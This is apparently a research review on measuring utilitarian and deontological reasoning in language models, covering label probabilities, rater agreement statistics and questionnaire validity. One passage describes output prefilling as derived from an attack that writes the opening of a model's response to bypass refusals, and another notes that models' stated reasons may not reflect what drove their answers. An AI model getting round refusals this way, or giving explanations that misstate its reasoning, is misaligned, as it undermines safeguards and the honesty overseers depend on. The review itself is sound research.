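| Gemma-7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |

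First-token readings underestimated the models most where they often differed from the written answers. Those models' written answers also changed less than their first-token readings when the options were reordered or the question contained typos. For Mistral, the two methods were about equally accurate and stable. Reading the first token therefore works well only when a model begins with its answer.

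These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested eight models, including the newer Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-4, on 14 sets of questions. They describe two ways the most probable first token can fail to show the model's answer. It may not be an option label, like the "I" in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may look like a label without being the answer, like the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

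As a remedy, the researchers inserted the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the model's response and read the next token. Average accuracy rose for all eight models, with gains from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. On Moral Stories, a set of questions about moral decisions, accuracy rose for seven of the eight. Phi-4 went from 83.4 to 93.2 per cent, but Gemma-7B fell from 77.5 to 64.3. There appears to be no similar comparison for the leading models of 2026.

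### What a fixed opening leaves unsolved

The phrase "From a" works similarly because it leads the model to name a framework next. Yuan and colleagues asked for the phrase in the prompt, so the model wrote it and could still refuse. Cappelletti and colleagues took their method from a type of attack that gets around a model's refusals by writing the beginning of its response. A researcher who inserted "From a" in this way could therefore get a label from a model that would otherwise decline to judge Dana.

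Neither a multiple-choice letter nor a framework label guarantees that the model's reasoning fits its choice. In a multiple-choice test, the letter B is the whole answer, so there is no reasoning to compare it with. A framework label describes text the model has not yet written, and that description may be inaccurate. The multiple-choice studies therefore support reading the label after "From a", but they cannot replace checking whether the sentence that follows fits the label.

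Even if every label matched its reasoning, the label probability would not show how utilitarian any one answer was. Yuan and colleagues define their goal using a scorer that reads the finished text and divides it between the two frameworks. The model produces the label probability before it writes most of that text. A probability of 0.62 for Dana's case could mean that 62 of every 100 answers are wholly utilitarian and 38 are wholly deontological. In that case, a user who wanted a single answer that gave some weight to both theories would not get one.

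Raters checked only whether each label matched the sentence that followed it, so their scores don't show whether a higher label probability goes with more strongly utilitarian reasoning. A further test could compare sentences that followed utilitarian labels given a probability of 0.55 with sentences that followed labels given 0.95. If raters found the second group no more utilitarian than the first, the probability would describe how often the model gives a type of reason, not how strongly it gives it.

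Researchers could also force the model to use the less probable label and see what it writes. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes this kind of experiment on school maths problems. The version of Gemma4-31B that had not been trained to follow instructions solved 70 per cent of the problems when it started with its most probable first token, and 55 per cent when it started with its twentieth most probable. The version trained to follow instructions solved nearly the same share whichever of the twenty tokens it started with, even though it gave the most probable one a probability of 0.995.

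Framework labels may behave differently from the opening word of a maths solution, which need not influence what follows, because the meaning of "deontology" should influence the rest of the sentence. But suppose a model gives "utilitarianism" a probability of 0.99 in Dana's case, and can defend the same verdict just as well when a researcher makes it write "deontology". The 0.99 would then be weak evidence that the verdict depended on consequences.

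### Reasons before and after the decision

The reasons a model gives also depend on whether it has already decided. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 85 models 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine. Each dilemma was a choice between two groups of one to five members, who varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. The model reasoned before deciding under one instruction and explained its decision afterwards under the other.

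Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasons and chose the ones that applied from a list of 16, eight for each theory. The theories were deontology and consequentialism, the broader family of views to which utilitarianism belongs. Saving the most lives counted as consequentialist, for example, and treating everyone as equal counted as deontological. The first reason on Gemini's list had a weight of 1, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. The score, called the *CDGap*, is

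$$\text{CDGap} = \text{consequentialist share} - \text{deontological share}$$

and runs from −1 to +1. An answer that appealed mainly to the number of lives and secondly to equality would have shares of two thirds and one third, and a score of 0.33.

Two graduate students in machine learning checked the classifier, Gemini. One labelled 64 responses and the other labelled eight of those. Gemini's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added reasons and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82. That is good for a choice among 16 reasons, but the students checked only responses in which the model had reasoned first. Explanations given after a decision, which are half of the comparison, were not checked. The students also didn't test whether each reason was matched to the right theory. "Pick randomly" counts as deontological, for example, although a person can choose randomly without believing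 in any duty to do so.

The average scores were as follows.

| Dilemmas | Reasons before the decision | Reasons after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fitness | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Explanations given after the decision were more consequentialist than reasoning given before it in all four types of dilemma. The paper's abstract describes reasoning before the decision as tending to favour deontology, but its overall average of 0.05 is slightly consequentialist. The rise of 0.18 between the columns is clearer. If every reason belongs to one theory or the other, the consequentialist share grew from about 53 to 62 per cent.

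The decisions changed too. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. They saved fewer people when they decided first, even though their explanations were more consequentialist in that condition. Consequentialist reasoning can still favour the smaller group. For example, a model can justify saving one doctor instead of five criminals by appealing to the doctor's future contribution to society. But because the decisions changed, the two columns describe explanations for different sets of decisions.

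Samway and colleagues also found that how often a model saved the larger group was more closely related to the reasons it gave before deciding than to those it gave afterwards. They suggest that a model may give the later reasons because it is expected to explain itself. The finding supports this only weakly, because it compares averages across models and does not show what led to any particular decision.

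Part of the difference may come from the wording of the prompt. Samway and colleagues first called the reasoning section "Scratchpad" in both conditions, but models usually wrote it first even when the prompt placed it second. They therefore renamed it "Reasoning" in the condition where the decision came first. Since Huang found that single words can change a model's moral answers considerably, a replication should use the same heading in both conditions.

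The result may also differ for models trained to reason at length. Samway and colleagues compared six of these with similar ordinary models that reasoned before deciding. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning model was more consequentialist. For example, QwQ 32B scored 0.18, against −0.09 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The exception was DeepSeek R1, which scored slightly lower than DeepSeek V3. So reasoning before a decision does not push every kind of model towards deontology.

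The reasons a model writes before its answer may not be the real ones either. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model produces on its way to an answer from the English meaning that people find in them. When training rewards only the final answer, the tokens need to help produce that answer, but they don't have to describe how the model reached it. A paragraph about Dana's duties could therefore improve the model's verdict without accurately describing what caused it.

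### A label that follows the verdict

Yuan and colleagues read the label after the model's verdict. If the shift found by Samway and colleagues applied here too, asking for the framework first would lower LLaMA-2's utilitarian figure by about nine points, from 62.5 to roughly 54 per cent. This estimate is rough because Samway and colleagues used life-and-death dilemmas and mostly newer models, and based their scores on classified reasons rather than labels. But it suggests that the order of the prompt could account for much of LLaMA-2's apparent preference for utilitarianism.

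The order matters less for the steering results. Yuan and colleagues used the same order with and without steering, so any constant shift would largely cancel out in the comparison. The order matters more for claims about which theory a model favours and for comparisons between studies that used different prompts.

Researchers could test whether the reasoning fits the label by rerunning the same 495 dilemmas and having the model give its reasons first, then the label, then the verdict. The label would then describe reasons the model had already written. Raters could read those reasons without seeing the label and say which framework they used, and the researchers could compare the raters' answers with the model's label probability for each dilemma.

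## Can raters tell how utilitarian or deontological a text is?

Raters who read a model's reasons without seeing its label can check the label only if they can recognise utilitarian and deontological reasoning. Different raters need to give the same text similar scores, and those scores need to depend on the reasons it gives, not on words such as "duty" or "utilitarian". In Huang's study, two models agreed on 99.3 per cent of answers, but they only recorded which action each answer chose, which is a much easier task.

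### Group averages and single texts

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six language models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Each copy wrote an argument and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. The models gave higher ratings in groups than alone when the dilemma involved harming someone directly. The researchers treated these ratings as utilitarian scores, so they needed to know whether the arguments were utilitarian too.

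The raters were 112 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, who saw about 1 per cent of the arguments. Two people rated each of these arguments on two 7-point scales, one for how far it supported a utilitarian approach and one for how far it supported a deontological approach. For dilemmas with a clear utilitarian choice, people's average ratings correlated at 0.58 with the models' own scores.

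A correlation of 0.58 is too low for scoring a single text. If *s* is the standard deviation of people's ratings, the standard deviation of the errors made in predicting them from the model's score is

$$s\sqrt{1 - r^2} = s\sqrt{1 - 0.58^2} \approx 0.81\,s$$

so knowing the model's score reduces the error by only about a fifth. With an *s* of 1.5 points, a predicted rating of 5 would have a 95 per cent range from 2.6 to beyond the top of the scale. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the argument with the higher model score would also have the higher human rating in about 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

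Group averages are much more precise. With 100 arguments in each of two groups, the standard error of the predicted difference would be about 0.17 points, so a difference of half a point would be easy to detect. This assumes that the scores relate to people's ratings in the same way in both groups. The correlation was 0.50 for Gemma 3's arguments and 0.76 for Llama 3.3's, but these correlations are based on only 20 and 26 arguments, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

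It is also unclear whether people responded to an argument's reasons or only to its conclusion. They rated arguments, whereas the models had rated actions. In these dilemmas, breaking the rule is the utilitarian choice, so a person could give an argument a high utilitarian rating just because it favoured breaking the rule. The correlation between people's ratings and the models' verdicts therefore doesn't show that people recognised utilitarian reasons. Dana's dilemma would be a better test, because either theory can support either verdict.

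Whether 0.58 is high or low also depends on how well people agree with each other. If the ratings of one person have a reliability of *R*, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If *R* were 0.40, the average of two people would have a reliability of 0.57, and no score could correlate with that average above about 0.76. A correlation of 0.58 would then be fairly close to the maximum. If *R* were 0.90, the maximum would be 0.97, and the models' scores would be missing much of what people agreed on.

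### Why a cosine of 0.859 is weaker than it looks

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each step by dividing 100 points among five frameworks: Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people. The top-scoring framework changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time.

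Three graduate research assistants with some background in ethics divided the points for a sample of steps. Each rated 30, of which 20 were the same for all three. Their scores had a mean cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's. For two sets of points *a* and *b*, the cosine is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The measure is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when no framework has points in both. Suppose a model gives 40 points to deontology, 30 to utilitarianism, and 20, 10 and 0 to the other three frameworks. The table compares this split with three others.

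| Other rater's points, in the same order | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 0.82 |
| 30 / 40 / 20 / 10 / 0 | 0.97 |
| 0 / 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 0.33 |

For the even split, the numerator is 20 × 100 = 2,000, and the two square roots are 44.7 and 54.8, which gives 0.82. A rater could get this result without reading the text. The second rater still scores 0.97 despite reversing the order of deontology and utilitarianism, which researchers studying these theories want to get right.

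The model's actual splits were often closer to even than this one. Huang and colleagues report that the leading framework most often received about 35 points. A split of 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with an even split, so a person who gave every framework 20 points might have matched the model better than the trained assistants did.

This does not show that the assistants rated badly. A person who gave 80 points to deontology and 20 to utilitarianism would have a cosine of only 0.81 with that same split, even though both put the same two frameworks first. This person would score lower than the one who did not read the text, simply for being decisive. Reporting agreement separately for utilitarian and deontological points would be more informative. Huang and colleagues share the assistants' responses with researchers on request, so someone else could calculate this.

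### How to report agreement

When raters choose categories, some of their agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues published suitable data in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), a year before they introduced the label probability. They asked ten people from Asia and ten from Europe to judge the behaviour in Reddit dilemmas under each theory. Under deontology, the two groups gave the same verdict in seven of ten published examples. The Asian group found the behaviour acceptable in five cases and the European group in six, so the agreement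 expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

In one example, a woman told her sister's boyfriend about the sister's genetic disease. The Asian group found this acceptable under deontology but not under utilitarianism, and the European group said the opposite. Ten examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but this one shows that people who know a theory's definition can still disagree about how to apply it.

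The same study compared people's judgements on 400 dilemmas with the combined judgement of four models. The two judgements matched in 56 per cent of cases under deontology and 61 per cent under utilitarianism. If each side had found half the cases acceptable, the kappas would be about 0.13 and 0.22. Agreement rose to 68 and 78 per cent in the cases people found clearest. The participants judged behaviour, not written arguments, so the results are only indirect evidence about raters.

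Chance agreement is highest when nearly all the answers are the same. The assistants in the study by Huang and colleagues also judged whether each change of framework was justified, and said yes in 94.4 per cent of 90 judgements. Two people who each said yes that often at random would agree 89 per cent of the time.

The model's scores for how well justified these changes were averaged about 0.19 out of 1. That average includes the roughly 17 per cent of reasoning that never changed framework, which automatically received 1. The reasoning that did change framework must have averaged only about 0.02. The paper cites the assistants' approval as support for the model's ratings, but on this question the assistants and the model appear to disagree almost completely.

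For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{text}}}{V_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

*V*<sub>text</sub> is the variance between texts, *V*<sub>rater</sub> is the variance from some raters being more generous than others, and *V*<sub>error</sub> is everything else. Some versions of the formula leave out *V*<sub>rater</sub>, which is reasonable if a researcher only wants to rank texts, but not if a score of 5 should mean the same thing whoever gives it. When the three assistants rated the coherence of whole pieces of reasoning from 0 to 100, the version without *V*<sub>rater</sub> gave only 0.395.

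Agreement between people is the right standard for a model rater. If any two people's scores correlate at 0.50, a model that also correlates at 0.50 with each person agrees with them as well as another person would. The same model would correlate at about 0.71 with a large group's average score, because averaging removes individual errors. A study that reports only the 0.71 makes the model look better than a human rater when it is just as good as one.

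Few figures are available on how much people agree about ethical grounds. The annotators in the study by Machidon and colleagues agreed so little about principles in the duty cases that a model could match them and still be a poor rater.

### Reasons or vocabulary?

Raters could also agree because they all react to the same words. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues found in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* that counting words is a poor way to identify moral reasons. They gave six models 90 short stories, each about a violation of one moral concern, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and collected 2,700 one-sentence explanations. A program that counted keywords identified the intended concern in 56.0 per cent of them, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing among the six concerns. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, since a model could appeal to loyalty in a story about fairness.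 A combined method reached 88.1 per cent, but it kept the keyword result whenever that matched the intended concern.

Simple measures of wording also did badly on the arguments collected by Keshmirian and colleagues. The models' acceptability scores correlated at between −0.16 and −0.19 with how much an argument focused on harm, and at between −0.04 and 0.08 with how concrete its words were. The scores correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings, so the ratings must have reflected something more than these features, though it may only have been the verdict.

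Visible labels can affect ratings even more than vocabulary. When GPT-OSS-120B rated the coherence of reasoning, it could see which framework had been assigned to each step, and its instructions said to give higher scores for staying with one framework. It gave an average of 92 to reasoning that did so and 60 to reasoning that changed framework often. The assistants had similar instructions but saw no labels, and they gave both kinds an average of 81. They may not have noticed the changes, or they may have rated carelessly, since 35 of their 90 ratings were exactly 80. Huang and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

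A cleaner test would keep the argument the same and remove or swap the words that name the framework. Suppose a researcher writes two arguments for reporting Tom. One is that padded claims would spread and cost everyone more, and the other is that Dana accepted a position of trust and owes the firm the truth. Each argument has three versions: one begins "From a utilitarian perspective", one begins "From a deontological perspective", and one has neither phrase. Each rater sees one version of each argument and scores how utilitarian it is from 1 to 7. The average scores might be as follows.

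| Argument | Utilitarian label | No label | Deontological label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Duty | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The consequences argument scores 2.4 points higher than the duty argument, averaged over the three versions. The utilitarian label produces scores 2.0 points higher than the deontological label, averaged over the two arguments. Both arguments recommend reporting Tom, so the verdict cannot explain these differences. The invented raters recognise the reasons, but the label affects their scores almost as much. Good raters' scores would differ greatly between the rows and hardly at all between the columns.

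A swapped label makes the text inconsistent, and a rater might reasonably give some weight to the writer's description of the argument. The unlabelled version avoids this problem.

Ordinary moral words such as "duty" are harder to remove than the names of theories, because they express part of the argument. A researcher could replace "Dana has a duty to be honest" with "Dana must be honest even if nobody gains from it" and ask other readers whether the meaning is the same. If they say it is but the rater's utilitarian score changes, the rater is probably responding to the word "duty".

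### Length and machine-written text

The same approach can test whether model raters favour long texts or texts by related models. For length, a researcher could add sentences that only repeat the facts of Dana's case. For related models, the researcher could have models from several developers rewrite the same argument, and have people check that the reasons had not changed.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, found a pattern that might come from such a preference. They added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for 143. The table shows how often people and models chose one of the new options.

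| Who chose | Written by people (%) | Written by GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 90.2 |
| Other closed models | 45.4 | 86.1 |
| Open models | 34.5 | 75.1 |

People chose the new options about equally often regardless of who wrote them, while the models chose GPT-5's far more often. GPT-5 favoured its own options only slightly more strongly than the other models did. If this is a bias, it is mainly a shared preference for machine-written text rather than a preference for one family of models.

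But the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5's options may also have been better. In a separate evaluation, experts scored options written by GPT-5 higher than those written by people on every criterion, including 92.6 against 76.9 out of 100 on a deontological checklist. Better options would not explain why people's choices hardly changed, though. Choosing an action is also different from rating an argument, so the gap is a reason to test model raters for such a bias but doesn't prove that they have it.

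### Can researchers average out the errors?

Supporters of rater scores can reply that these errors are at least visible. If one rater gives Dana's answer a 2 and another gives it a 5, a researcher can read the answer, ask both raters for their reasons and improve the instructions. A label probability gives the researcher no such disagreement to investigate, even if the model just prefers one of the label words.

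The model's written comments helped Huang and colleagues discover that they had matched some ratings to the wrong texts. One piece of reasoning changed framework at every step, but the rating attached to it gave a coherence score of 92 and a comment that the reasoning never changed framework. Correcting the matches raised the correlation between the model's ratings and the researchers' own measure of consistency from 0.715 to 0.961. They do not claim the higher figure as independent support, because the model's instructions contained much the same rule as the measure.

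Averaging repeated ratings also reduces random error. In the study by Oliver and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the behaviour in each story for wrongness five times. The reliability was 0.51 for a single rating and 0.84 for the average of all five, which is the value the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

But those five ratings came from the same model, so any error that it makes every time is still in the average. The same is true of different raters who share a bias. If each rater's errors have a variance of σ² and any two raters' errors correlate at *ρ*, the variance of the error in the average of *k* raters is

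$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With a *ρ* of 0.3, even a thousand raters would leave about 30 per cent of the original error variance, about as much as three or four independent raters would leave. This could happen with the 15 models tested by Choi and colleagues, which on average chose the new options in 41 per cent of dilemmas when people had written them and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. If that gap is a bias, using all 15 models would not remove it.

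One extreme rater can also distort a simple average. Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding an artificial rater, which gave random scores of 0 or 1, to a group of four models that usually gave moderate scores. The average agreed more closely with the random rater than with any of the four models under all five moral theories they used. When they weighted the raters by estimated reliability, the random rater had almost no effect.

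This kind of weighting does not correct for shared bias, because it estimates reliability from how well the raters agree. If four raters responded to the word "utilitarian" and a fifth responded to the argument, the method would probably treat the fifth as the unreliable one. Researchers can guard against this by using human raters as well as models from several developers, and by including some texts with removed or swapped labels in every batch. They could then measure how much the labels affected the raters in that study.

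## Are values questionnaires valid when a language model answers them?

Many studies of AI values take their questions from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, which saves work and allows a direct comparison with human scores. But a questionnaire that measures sexism or utilitarianism in people may measure something else in a model, even if the researcher calculates exact probabilities or has careful raters score the answers.

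### What validation on people shows

Psychologists validate a questionnaire by giving it to hundreds of people and studying how their answers vary. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others, the statements probably reflect a common attitude. Psychologists then check whether people with high scores behave as expected. Both kinds of evidence depend on differences between people, so giving a single model the same questionnaire a hundred times does not produce comparable evidence.

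Factor analysis groups a questionnaire's statements by how closely respondents' answers to them correlate. To apply it to language models, a researcher could treat several models as the respondents, or ask one model to play many characters. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did not use factor analysis in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* because they found problems with both approaches. Nobody has established which differences between models correspond to individual differences between people, and results from invented characters may depend on which characters the researcher chose. They also cite two studies of personality tests in which the groups of statements found for models did not match those found for people.

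People and models can respond very differently to reverse-worded statements. A test of sexism might include "Women are too easily offended" and "Feminists are making entirely reasonable demands of men". A sexist person would agree with the first and disagree with the second. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. The correlation between average agreement with ordinary statements and average agreement with reverse-worded ones was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. Models that agreed more with one set therefore tended to agree more with its opposite. A general response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's.

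This bias can make a bad questionnaire look reliable. A common measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* statements with equal variances and an average correlation of *r̄* is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Suppose ten statements are all worded in the same direction, and a tendency to agree makes every pair of answers correlate at 0.5. Alpha is then 0.91, which looks excellent. If five of the statements are reverse-worded and the researcher reverses their scores, the 20 pairs worded in the same direction still correlate at 0.5, but the other 25 correlate at −0.5. The average correlation is then −0.06 and alpha is about −1.1. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in real questionnaires, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 when all the statements were worded in one direction and near or below zero when the questionnaire was balanced.

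### One item, scored in both ways

Suppose a questionnaire asks for agreement with "It is right to break a rule whenever that does more good overall", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A researcher reads the probabilities of the seven numbers, divides them by their total, and gets 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. The mean is

$$1(0.05) + 2(0.05) + 3(0.10) + 4(0.10) + 5(0.20) + 6(0.30) + 7(0.20) = 5.05$$

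and the standard deviation is 1.69. Under greedy decoding the model would answer 6 every time.

The researcher then asks for the model's view in its own words, and it writes, "Often, yes, but I would not break a promise for a small benefit." One rater scores its agreement at 5, and another at 4 because the exception seems important to her. The first rater's 5 is close to 5.05, but it is a score for one written answer, while 5.05 is an average over answers the model might have given. It would be fairer to collect 50 free-text answers, score each one, and compare the distribution of those scores with the distribution that produced the 5.05.

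Two models can also have the same mean but answer very differently. A model that answers 1 half the time and 7 half the time has a mean of 4, as does a model that always answers 4, but their standard deviations are 3 and 0. The first model's answer might depend on some detail in the prompt, while the second might answer 4 because there are good arguments on both sides or to avoid the question. The probabilities of the seven numbers can't distinguish between these last two cases, but the free text could. Studies should therefore report the whole distribution, or at least the standard deviation, with the mean.

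### A utilitarianism scale for models

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models. The scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Five concern *impartial beneficence*, the view that we should help everyone equally even at a cost to ourselves. One is that it is wrong to keep money we don't need if we could give it to effective causes. The other four concern *instrumental harm*, the view that it can be right to harm some people to help more. A consistent utilitarian would agree with both sets.

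The original instructions describe only points 1, 4 and 7, and models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt. Marraffini and colleagues therefore wrote six versions that listed every option, some with numbers and some with words. Some versions also reversed the order or the meaning of the options. Each model reasoned before answering and answered each version of each statement ten times, giving 540 answers per model. Some of the averages are below.

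| Respondents | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most of the models they tested, all of which are now old, strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The finding on harm is more consistent, since ten of the eleven models with usable harm scores were below the human average. Strong support for beneficence came mainly from smaller models, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were at or below the human level.

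Reversing the options does not remove a general tendency to agree, because the statements stay the same. But such a tendency would raise both of Gemma's scores, so it cannot explain why they are almost four points apart. Combining the two sets of statements into a single utilitarian score can also mislead. Averaged over all nine statements, Gemma scores 4.49 and lay people 3.50, so Gemma looks more utilitarian even though it rejects harm more firmly than people do.

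Some of the study's averages also hid contradictory answers. Falcon 40B had a mean of 4.27 for beneficence with a standard deviation of 2.76, close to the largest possible for that mean, so most of its answers must have been near 1 or 7. Marraffini and colleagues dropped this result and four others as uninformative, using a cut-off they chose by looking at a histogram. However, they calculated the standard deviation across all the statements together. A model that always answered 7 to three of the beneficence statements and 1 to the other two would have a standard deviation of 2.94, and they might drop it for inconsistency although it never changed an answer. They could have avoided this by calculating the standard deviation for each statement separately.

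As a further check, the researchers had GPT-4 write new statements and kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them. Nine models gave similar average scores on the new and the original statements, which makes it less likely that the results depended on a few odd or memorised sentences. However, the test allowed differences of up to one point, which is large compared with the 0.34 points between Claude 3 Opus and lay people on harm. No people have rated the new statements, so the models' scores on them can't be compared with a human average.

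### Forced choice

A tendency to agree cannot affect the answer when a question asks the model to choose between two courses of action. For example, a model could choose between "Dana should do whatever leads to the best outcome" and "Dana should do what she owes her employer" instead of rating a statement about rules. However, this forced-choice format cannot record a slight preference or a judgement that both options are reasonable. The model may also tend to choose whichever option comes second.

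Earlier research does not settle which format is better. Didenko and colleagues, who did not compare formats themselves, cite three studies. In one, models' survey choices became almost random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural differences became stronger without fixed options. The third found reasonable consistency between multiple-choice and open answers.

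Their own benchmark has 224 forced-choice scenarios about two dimensions of culture: sacred against secular values, and obedience against personal freedom. The scenarios cover seven subjects, such as family and work, and place the model in one of four roles, such as adviser or agent. Twenty models answered, and each model's score is the share of its answers that favour secular values or personal freedom.

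Didenko and colleagues validated the benchmark by checking whether it ranked the models in the same order in different conditions. They used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every ranking is identical. Random rankings give an average of 1/*m* for *m* conditions, so chance alone gives 0.25 for the four roles. *W* converts to an average rank correlation by

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

so that a *W* of 0.50 across four roles would mean an average correlation of only 0.33. Agreement was above chance for changes of role, subject, language and temperature. But the scores themselves moved a good deal. Models favoured the secular or freer option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57 per cent when acting as an agent. The ranking was stable mainly at the ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always first or second, while GPT-OSS-120B moved from 4th to 18th on secular values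 depending on the role.

A stable bias, such as a preference for the second option, can also produce a stable ranking. In the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the secular or freer option, that option came second 91.5 per cent of the time, and the main experiment never reversed the order. If one model chose the second option ten percentage points too often, its score would rise by about eight points in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but its details are missing from their records, and they plan to repeat the test with both orders. They had no human baseline and no outside measure of behaviour. Their evidence therefore supports comparisons between the highest- and lowest-ranked models on this benchmark, but doesn't show that the benchmark measures cultural values.

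### Asking for the proportions directly

A researcher can also ask a model to state how people's answers are distributed. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how people would rate the morality of 144 scenarios from −4 to +4. In one method, the model stated the proportion of people who would choose each rating. In another, it stated the mean and standard deviation, and the researchers built a bell-shaped distribution from them. They compared these predictions with the answers of 727 Americans and with the results of the usual method, which is to ask a model for its own rating 500 times.

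Their measures of distance compare whole distributions. Total variation distance is

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the shares of answer *k* in the two distributions. For the model split between 1 and 7 and the model that always answers 4, this distance is 1, the maximum, although the means are equal.

Stated distributions were usually closer to the human answers than repeated sampling was, and they also did better in a second test on family values in 32 countries. The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did well with stated proportions, but GPT-3.5 did poorly with them and better with a mean and standard deviation. Qwen-3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The mean and standard deviation method produces a bell-shaped distribution, so it cannot represent divided opinions with half the answers at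 each end.

This method needs no access to token probabilities and produces a graded answer from a single request. But the models were predicting what people think, and a model could accurately predict that most Americans would condemn Tom's false claim while giving Dana different advice. To measure the model's own answers, a researcher would have to ask it to predict how many of its next 100 answers would favour reporting Tom, then collect 100 answers to check. The study gives some reason to doubt that models can predict their own answers well. Models could predict fairly well which scenarios people would disagree about, but GPT-5's confidence in its own ratings was unrelated to how close they were to the human average (*r* = −0.02).

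### Reliability in 17 models

Jung and colleagues tested whether three established questionnaires work on language models. One measures sexism, another racism against Black Americans, and the third five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Seventeen models, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each item separately, in five runs. They reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, or changed the prompt's final colon to a question mark. The table shows the share of answers that stayed exactly the same, averaged here over the 17 models.

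| Questionnaire | Reworded items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Racism | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Jung and colleagues call the results for rewording acceptable and those for reversed options poor, although the two changes altered about the same share of answers. They judged the results by different standards. Reversing the options should change nothing, so they expected a consistency close to 1. Rewording can change the meaning slightly, so they gave both wordings to 144 people and accepted any model whose consistency was not an outlier among theirs. This second test is lenient, because only about one person in 290 would fall below the lower limit if people's consistency followed a bell curve.

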